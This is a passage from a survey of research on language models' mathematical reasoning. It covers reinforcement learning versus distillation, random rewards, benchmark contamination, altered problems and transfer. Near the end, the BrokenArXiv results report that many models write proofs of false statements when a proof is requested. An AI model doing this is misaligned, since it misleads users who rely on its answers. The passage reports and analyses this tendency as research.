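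The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 17.7% on MATH for Qwen2.5-7B, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5%. If the output limit or the answer format lowered the models' starting scores, some of the gain may have come from adapting to the test.

### Building new procedures from old steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues looked for new ability in a setting where a program could check every step. They invented a language with 20 letters, each of which can expand into certain strings. If b expands into dff, then dff can contract back to b. They first trained a small model on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long string to one particular letter, and the reward depended only on the last letter and the format.

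The model could write at most 256 tokens, which wasn't enough to make every contraction separately on the harder problems, so it needed shortcuts. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, then bae can become a in one step. The pretraining data contained only examples that made these contractions one at a time.

In 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, using valid shortcuts. These shortcuts came late in training. Those that merge successive contractions began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and became more common than single contractions only at around 12,500. If the researchers had stopped training early, they would have seen little more than improvement at steps the model could already do.

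They also fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts. This worked faster at first but soon levelled off. The fine-tuned model tried many shortcuts too, but most were invalid. The researchers suggest that GRPO was more selective because it also learns from failed attempts.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, first teaching the model to remove one gate at a time. On four sets of 40 circuits that were too long for this method, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in the respective sets within 16 attempts, and every success used at least one valid shortcut. It also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which no training problem had required, and did so correctly in 7 of the 9 test circuits where the researchers checked for it.

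However, the problems were hard only because of the token limit. With more tokens, the starting model might have solved many of them one step at a time. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the model a shorter method, but not necessarily how to solve problems it couldn't have solved at any length. Learning that method is still more than choosing among complete solutions the model already wrote occasionally, and much of mathematical skill consists of using a known result in place of a long derivation.

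### What the base model must already know

The shortcuts depended on the pretraining data. When single contractions seldom followed one another in that data, reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts. Adding more contractions without putting them in sequence didn't help. The data needed to include sustained chains of simplification, even though none of those chains contained a shortcut.

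Zhang, Neubig and Yue found a similar requirement for new story settings. Half of their reinforcement learning problems used a setting that was rare or absent in pretraining. When the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve problems in it. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. The model apparently has to learn a setting's vocabulary and simplest relations in pretraining before reinforcement learning can connect them to reasoning it learned elsewhere.

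Pretraining also affects the format of a model's solutions. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and three collections of worked solutions, two written in code and one in ordinary language. Each collection had a recognisable format, so the researchers could tell which one a new solution resembled. Within one pass through the GSM8K training problems, reinforcement learning made a small model use one format almost exclusively. Its accuracy rose most during this change, but pass@64 fell slightly by the end.

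Reinforcement learning usually, but not always, moved the model to the format in which it was most accurate. One small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and training moved it to the second, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data, the model started with a similar mix but moved to the first format, and its final accuracy was lower. So reinforcement learning can strengthen a less accurate format even when a more accurate one is available. The larger model tended to write solutions in ordinary language, perhaps because it was better at reasoning without code.

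In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied habits that matter more than format. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did poorly at first. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

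Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' solutions: checking results, giving up on a failing approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before training. To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed them. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen. Fine-tuning it on solutions of the same length filled with meaningless tokens left its accuracy at about 30% to 35%, so the extra length alone didn't help.

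Solutions with the right habits but wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones. This suggests that a model needs ways of exploring a problem more than it needs correct examples, at least in a game with simple arithmetic. Reinforcement learning followed and rewarded only right answers, so the result doesn't show that mistakes in training data are harmless. When the researchers continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text, filtered to contain more of these habits, it also improved as quickly as Qwen. Human text can supply the habits, but ordinary text may contain too few of them.

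As with Olmo 3, though, these base models may not have gained their abilities from human writing alone. Other models generated all three collections of solutions in the *Echo Chamber* experiments, and Zhao and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers haven't released the generated mathematics and code in its pretraining data.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained chess models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the better it did on the puzzles after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models with more pretraining data also tended to improve faster. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical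 text.

On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also strengthened some wrong moves that the model already preferred. The test puzzles weren't in the training set, so the reward never corrected these errors directly. This may be how a tempting human mistake persists through reinforcement learning, and it helps explain why pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models while pass@1 rose.

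### Learning when to use a skill

A base model that already has the necessary skills might do almost as well as a trained model if it were made to use them at the right times. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version trained to write long chains of thought. Four of the trained models had learned by reinforcement learning, four by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and one, QwQ-32B, by fine-tuning on worked reasoning followed by reinforcement learning.

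The researchers first used patterns in each trained model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a goal. For each type, they found a vector, or list of numbers, that made the base model write that kind of step when added to its internal activity. They then had the base model write the solution while the trained model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the trained model's activity to choose the type of step that should come next and added the matching vector to the base model's activity.

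For the models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and trained versions, averaged over GSM8K and two sets of MATH problems. The corresponding figure for distillation was 11%, which seems to include QwQ-32B. The four models trained by distillation alone averaged 8.5%. These are some of the scores on 500 MATH problems:

| Trained model | Training | Base model alone | Base model with vectors | Trained model | Gap recovered |
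|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

When the researchers instead added the vector for a random type of step, recovery in two of the models fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. With vectors in random directions, the models performed worse than with no help.

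Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning.

But failure to recover the gain from distillation is weak evidence that distillation teaches new skills, because, as Venhoff and colleagues accept, their vectors may be poor at reproducing what distillation changed. The 76% also overstates how much the base model can do alone, because the trained model had to read the whole solution and guide the base model. For the two largest models trained by reinforcement learning, the method recovered only about half of the gap on the harder tests, so timing may explain less of the gain as models get larger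 and problems get harder.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, combined two models more simply. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base model write solutions, but replaced its next token with the trained model's whenever the two models' most probable tokens differed. These replacements made up about 4% of the text and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from GRPO.

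The trained model began its solutions with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2%, which accounted for about a third of the gain. Most of the gain came from later choices. In one example, the base model missed an overlap between two groups of solutions, but with the replacements it checked for the overlap and got the right answer.

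The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning only strengthens the base model's existing preferences. They sampled solutions with probabilities proportional to the fourth power of the base model's own, so a solution twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This added about 2 points on MATH, compared with 13 for reinforcement learning, and gave no consistent gain on the AIME. The sampling method also produced more repetitive and unfinished solutions on the AIME, so it may not have been a fair test there.

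The combined model also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. A model can gain most of the accuracy of reinforcement learning without losing as much coverage, though this method is slow because both models must run at every token. Training may still have taught the model a lot even though few tokens were replaced, because the choice of approach can depend on a single word, and choosing that word well may require understanding the whole problem.

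### Random rewards and contamination

Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Random rewards are equally likely to go to right and wrong solutions, so they shouldn't teach the model any mathematics. Yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Chaudhry's reward for stating any final answer, right or wrong, likewise improved results on counting puzzles.

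With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations.

One explanation is clipping, which restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 90% can't reach a limit of 1.2 times its old value, because that would be 108%. Random rewards can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style like computer code. This style may suit MATH problems, so using it more often could raise the model's score. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that, with random rewards and clipping, training mainly changes how varied a model's output is.

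Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the training data included test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model had evidently seen many of the problems in training. Training with random rewards could then make it recall memorized answers more often. On a new test that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

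The remaining explanation is that stronger models have more useful behaviour for random updates to bring out. Its supporters calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives some support to the idea that prompts bring out such behaviour. It trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which contain no problem to remember. Results differed greatly depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The instruction may bring out mathematical habits that random updates can then strengthen.

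The experiments used different prompts, clipping rules and models, so *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. Contamination best explains why Qwen's gains were large on an old test and small on a new one, but it can't easily explain the effect of random strings.

Contamination also affects the dispute about pass@k. If a base model has memorised some answers, it may produce them occasionally in hundreds of attempts, and its pass@k will overstate its reasoning ability. This could exaggerate the crossing for Qwen models on MATH. It is less likely to explain the same crossing in Llama-3.1-8B, which could complete very few of the problems from memory.

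## Altered and newly written problems

Researchers have three ways to check whether a model's higher scores come from more than memorised answers. They can change the names and numbers in a known problem, change a condition so that the usual method fails, or write new problems after the model's training has ended.

Suppose ten people sit at a round table and a host picks three of them at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12, because there are 120 possible groups of three and ten of them are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle.

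With twelve people at the table, the same method gives 12/220, or 3/55. A model that had memorised only the answer would still give 1/12, but one that had memorised the method would get this version right.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead changes a condition of this problem. The three people now give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to pick three people in order. Any of the 10 people can present second, and that person's two neighbours can present first and third in either order, so 20 of the 720 ways work and the probability is 1/36. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the three had to sit together but ignored the order and answered 1/12.

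### A second GSM8K

New problems rule out memorised answers, but a lower score on them suggests contamination only if they are no harder than the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, from people who used no language models. They also checked whether these problems were harder than those in GSM8K.

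Other people then tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than chance. In 15 minutes, people solved 4.4 of the new problems on average and 4.1 of the old ones. Two models that predate GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets.

Later models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them in almost every size and version, and models that gave GSM8K's exact text a higher probability tended to drop more. But these models weren't relying on memory alone. Phi-2 scored 6% lower and still solved more than half of the new problems.

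The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Their developers may have removed test problems from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

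### Changing names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models on these versions.

They also made two harder sets. One adds clauses that change the calculation. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Two added clauses lower the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and take 25% off bills over $10, so the call costs $18.

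The other set adds a clause that seems relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table shows the accuracy of some of the models, in percent:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
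|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and couldn't reason logically. The drops in score from new names and numbers only weakly support this, because the original score comes from only 100 questions. At 88%, that score has a standard error of up to about 3 points.

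Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the study on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change, even without correcting for multiple tests. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant. However, a test with 100 original questions could easily miss a small drop, so the other 12 models may still have had one.

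Mirzadeh and colleagues judged that the size of the numbers didn't matter much. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model got 98.9% of its written calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But if a solution takes four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of failure rises from 4.3% to 6.6%. That would account for about 2 of the 8 percentage points this model lost.

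In tests by Długosz and colleagues, large numbers no longer had an effect when the models wrote a program for the computer to run. But a model can still misread the problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a program-based method was the least robust to new names and numbers, and noted that a program for the wrong problem will still run without any sign of error.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, anyone who has understood a problem should solve every version of it, so success shouldn't vary by chance from one version to the next. This is a reasonable standard for dependable reasoning, and the smaller models clearly failed it. But failing it doesn't show that a model can't reason at all, since people also make occasional mistakes.

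The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, which Długosz and colleagues didn't re-examine. Adding eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause to the prompt didn't recover most of the lost accuracy. Some of these problems are ambiguous. In one, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer leaves out the donation, but a careful reader might think it was meant to count.

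### Changing a condition

For *MATH-Perturb*, 12 doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. The simple version of each can be solved by the original method, and the hard version can't, although its wording is nearly the same. Both have a different answer from the original. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
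| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath-13B's results are the clearest sign of memorisation. On problems from MATH's training set, it scored 32.3%, but only 7.3% after a simple change to the problems. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% before the change and 7.8% after it. The strongest models scored almost as well after simple changes as before, so they must have learned at least the methods.

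The hard changes lowered every model's score, partly because the students deliberately chose changes that required more advanced methods. To estimate how many errors came instead from applying the original problem's assumptions or method, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that this caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. The share was larger for o1-mini, the stronger model, which made fewer errors of other kinds.

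### Fresh competitions

Yearly competitions provide new problems that are hard enough to test better models. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on these problems soon after each contest. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), MathArena began with 30 models and four contests from early 2025, and flagged models released after a contest.

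By May 2026, the best models had nearly perfect scores on contests that ask only for a final answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's own account, reports that GPT-5.5 got 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 Harvard-MIT tournament. GPT-5.5 also got 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. The best model available before the 2025 olympiad scored just under 5% on it.

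GPT-5.5 came out after all three contests it was tested on, so its developers could have trained it on the problems. *EEFSUVA* (2025) raises the same objection to earlier MathArena results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It tests models on lesser-known olympiads, where they did even worse than on the International Mathematical Olympiad. But those contests were at least five years old, so their problems could have been in the training data too.

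The 2025 Putnam gives much stronger evidence. The organisers agreed to mark solutions from AI systems that already existed when the contest took place, so none of the systems could have trained on the problems or remembered their proofs. The official jury gave 86% to DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which used DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure for checking and rewriting proofs. That score would have put it among the top three human contestants. New contest problems often resemble old ones, so familiar methods may have helped.

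### Probable answers on o1

A model can also solve new problems and still do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, as GPT-4 did in McCoy and colleagues' tests. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of those tests on a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

Task rarity had a much smaller effect on o1. It did about equally well on the common and rare tasks in all five pairs, including the two linear functions, though some tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. When the team made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

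The probability of the correct answer still had a strong effect on o1. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. o1 got 92% right when the decoded message was a likely piece of English and 47% right when it was very unlikely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely messages. The length of the reasoning could differ even when accuracy was the same. o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it needed far more tokens for the second letters.

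McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may favor probable text at every step of writing, and again if it chooses between several lines of reasoning. None of the four tasks on which they varied the answer's probability was mathematical, so the size of the effect in mathematics is unknown. No one seems to have published the same tests on models from 2025 or 2026, but studies of riddles and word problems show that familiar patterns still mislead some of these models.

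### Familiar riddles and senseless problems

In a well-known riddle, a father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying "he is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. An altered version might state outright that the surgeon is the boy's father, which leaves nothing to work out, but a model may still answer that the surgeon is his mother.

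*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine recent models on riddles and on questions that look like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. The models answered 84.9% of the riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the plain questions, and all nine did worse on the latter. Memorization probably raised the riddle scores. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models could often complete it almost word for word, and the models that did this more often also solved more riddles.

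An altered riddle can be ambiguous, because a model might reasonably treat the change as a typo and answer the original riddle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tried to avoid this by rewriting the questions until the models' responses showed a single interpretation. This makes failures easier to interpret, but it may remove the versions that confuse models most.

Some word problems make no sense. In a French study from 1980, researchers told first- and second-graders that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain is. Most of the children (78%) calculated an answer from the numbers, usually 36. Children learn to expect a numerical answer to every problem in a mathematics lesson, even when they know the question is absurd.

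Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, tested five OpenAI models on ordinary word problems and on problems of this kind, such as one in which Steve has four 2.5-metre planks and wants 1-metre planks. Dividing the total length gives 10, but he can get only 8 because he can't join the leftover pieces. On 39 classic problems that are senseless or need knowledge of the real world, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 to 80% for both o3 and GPT-5.

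The reasoning model o3 solved all 213 ordinary problems in all five attempts, but it calculated an answer in 29% of its attempts at senseless ones. The models were best at rejecting questions like the one about the captain. That puzzle is famous, so they may have learned the right response from text rather than noticed that information was missing.

Strohmaier and colleagues argue that language models turn the text directly into a solution without picturing the situation, but the results don't establish this. On problems like the one about the planks, o3 took the real world into account in 85% of its answers. The prompt also told the models that they were solving a mathematical word problem, which suggests that a solution exists.

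Many training problems may encourage the same habit. In a random sample of 100 problems from SVAMP, a popular set that gives a numerical answer for every problem, the researchers found 9 that made no sense. Training on such problems rewards a model for calculating an answer but not for pointing out that the question has none.

### The kinds of errors that remain

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes of errors on ordinary problems. They read 583 wrong solutions to MATH problems by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and sorted the errors into 21 classes in five groups:

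| Group | Errors | Compared with 583 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic | 230 | 39.5% |
| Misunderstanding the problem | 185 | 31.7% |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 | 23.2% |
| Missing or confused knowledge | 32 | 5.5% |
| Other | 52 | 8.9% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some solutions had more than one class of error. Simple calculation errors made up 61 of the 135 errors in arithmetic and algebra, and appeared in about 10% of the solutions. The largest single class, with 77 errors, was applying a theorem where its conditions didn't hold or mishandling its conclusion. In 37 cases, the model worked out the right answer and then wrote down a different one.

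So this model usually had the mathematical knowledge it needed but used it in the wrong place or missed part of the question. These results come from one model with 70 billion parameters and exclude solutions longer than 1,024 tokens. The leading models now solve nearly all of MATH, and their few remaining errors there may be of other kinds.

The mix of errors also depends on the problems. In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, Zhang and Graf (2025) used new problems of kinds that language models tend to get wrong, and found more procedural slips than conceptual misunderstandings. When multiplying two five-digit numbers, o1 was right in all 30 attempts and GPT-4o in only 2. DeepSeek-V3 was right in 28, but DeepSeek-R1, which had been through much more reinforcement learning, was right in only 4. Zhang and Graf attribute this to excessive re-examination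 of intermediate steps. The test used only ten different multiplications, but it shows that training on reasoning doesn't improve every kind of calculation.

### Missing ability or a learned habit

A model that gives the familiar answer to an altered problem may be unable to solve it, or it may be able to but fall back on a habit from training. More attempts and reminders shouldn't help much if the model lacks the ability. If the error comes from habit, the model should solve the problem in some attempts, its wrong answers should often match the familiar one, and a reminder about the changed condition should help.

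Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts at the altered round-table problem fit both explanations. It answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts, so it was able to solve the problem. Of the 10 wrong answers, 3 came from the habit of returning to the original problem and 7 had other causes.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives more direct evidence that reasoning models can fall back on familiar solutions out of habit. It tested models such as o3 and Qwen3-32B on altered AIME problems and well-known puzzles. The models sometimes interpreted the changed condition correctly in their reasoning, then set it aside and reached a wrong answer by using the solution to the original problem.

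Reminders have had mixed results. Yoshida and colleagues wrote a prompt to ask the model, among other things, whether its solution uses every condition in the problem. In one problem, a friend has at least 200 eggs, and one egg is left over whether the friend packs them in twelves or in thirteens. With the ordinary prompt, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 157, which leaves the right remainder but is below 200. With the new prompt, it added 156 and got the right answer, 313.

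Across 4,300 MATH problems, however, the prompt reduced the Llama model's wrong answers by only about 3%, from 1,111 to 1,079 on average, so most of its errors weren't the kind that a general reminder can prevent. Qwen3-32B's wrong answers fell by 36%, from 692 to 443. Some of that gain may come from better formatting or shorter solutions, because the test accepted only answers in exactly the expected form and cut off long outputs.

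The newest evidence comes from a MathArena test called BrokenArXiv. It takes results from the abstracts of new research papers and changes them into false statements, for example by reversing an implication. The model has to prove the statement, and passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. MathArena also has a test of research questions with a definite answer, called ArXivMath. These are the scores from May 2026, in percent:

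| Model | Research questions | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 | 4.5 |

Mathematical ability can't easily explain these differences. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well on the research questions, but GPT-5.4 avoided giving a false proof more than twice as often. GPT-5.5 scored only 7 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the research questions, but 34 points higher on the false statements. This suggests that most of the models had a strong tendency to produce whatever proof the user asked for, and that developers can greatly reduce this tendency.

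This tendency differs from recalling an old riddle because the results were new, so the models had no familiar proof to repeat. It could come from pretraining, since textbooks nearly always follow a request for a proof with a proof, or from post-training, where the problems nearly always have a solution and attempts get more reward than refusals. To find out which, researchers would have to give the same false statements to a base model and its post-trained versions. If the tendency were stronger after post-training, developers would be adding an error at the stage meant to remove errors.

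## Transfer between mathematics and other kinds of problem

Transfer occurs when training on one kind of problem improves results on another. It is a wider idea than solving the same problem with new names and numbers, which usually takes the same method. Skill may carry over from easy mathematics to hard. For example, a model that learns to count the rectangles inside an octagon may get better at counting them in a 12-sided polygon. Practice in number theory may help with algebra, training on mathematics may help a model write programs, and training on logic puzzles may help it solve olympiad problems.

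Transfer is most dependable when the new problems are only slightly harder than those in training, though the gains vary a lot. Gains from mathematics often carry over to science questions, and gains from puzzles can carry over to mathematics, but both depend on the starting model and the training. Transfer is least dependable when the model must combine two skills or find a new method, as hard mathematics often requires.

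### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested these cases separately. They wrote programs that generate 40 types of problem from six branches of mathematics at several levels of difficulty. They then used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems for each test.

In the test of difficulty, the model trained on levels 1 and 2 and was then tested on level 3. On logic puzzles, where it had started at about 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practised levels and by 53 at level 3. On geometry, it rose by 31 points at the practised levels but only 8 at level 3. On finding the greatest common divisor, accuracy at level 3 rose from 6% to 10%. After training on levels 1 to 4, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%. Zhao and colleagues also saw gains on harder questions in the *Echo Chamber* experiments, but the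 *OMEGA* results suggest that such gains fade within a few levels.

Harder problems can lead models to calculate less and guess more, as well as giving them more chances to make mistakes. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong solutions to problems about the rank of a matrix (the number of its linearly independent rows). As the matrices grew, the share of the text spent on calculation fell from about 65% to under 40%, while the share spent guessing the answer rose. The remaining calculations were more accurate than those for smaller matrices.

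Researchers trained a model on two kinds of problem separately, then gave it problems that need both, to test whether it could combine the skills. One such problem asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first polynomial is (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second is (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. The model had practised finding common divisors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, but it did not improve on problems that combined the two. For most other pairs of skills, the gains on combined problems were small, such as 6 points, even when one of the separate skills had improved by nearly 70 points.

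The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. When the researchers replaced one of the practised skills with a related one, the gain shrank considerably, and replacing both often eliminated the gain or turned it into a loss. This is indirect evidence about transfer between branches of mathematics, and it suggests that practising a related skill helps much less than practising the skill a problem needs.

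The hardest test required a new method. One kind of training problem is to count the five-letter words that use letters from a set of three c's, two a's and two t's. The usual method is to go through the cases by the number of c's. The test problem is to count the words of length n that use letters from a set of n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Going through the cases is slow. It is faster to count the 3ⁿ words possible with unlimited copies and subtract the three that use the same letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

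Accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but there the model used its old method on variants simple enough for that method to work. In the matrix problems, training raised accuracy on the ordinary ones by 56 points but lowered it from 70% to about 40% on those that needed a different approach. Training apparently strengthened the usual method and weakened the one those problems needed.

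These were short training runs on a small model, so they can't show that reinforcement learning never produces a new method. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments, valid shortcuts became common only after thousands of iterations, under a token limit that made the old method fail. In *OMEGA*, the familiar method always worked on the training problems, so the reward did not favour looking for another.

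### From mathematics to other tasks

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025; later at the machine learning conference ICML 2026) is the largest comparison of how mathematical training affects other abilities. The researchers tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on three groups of tasks: mathematics; reasoning in other subjects, such as programming, science, planning and medicine; and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

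They measured transfer with an index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics).

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% of their old value and its science scores by 10%, the index for science is 20. A negative index means the model got worse at the other tasks.

The results cover nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning and six trained by reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine fine-tuned models got worse, with indices from about −3 to −166, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models improved. On reasoning in other subjects, however, eight of the nine fine-tuned models also improved. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model that already follows instructions well can lose more of that ability, and seven of the fine-tuned models started from instruction-tuned versions, while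 all six reinforcement-learning models started from base models.

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment, in which they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning (GRPO). Two others imitated correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, one with its long reasoning and the other with only short solutions. These are some of the scores, in percent:

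| Test | Base model | Imitating long reasoning | Imitating short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
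| Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| Telling true statements from false | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

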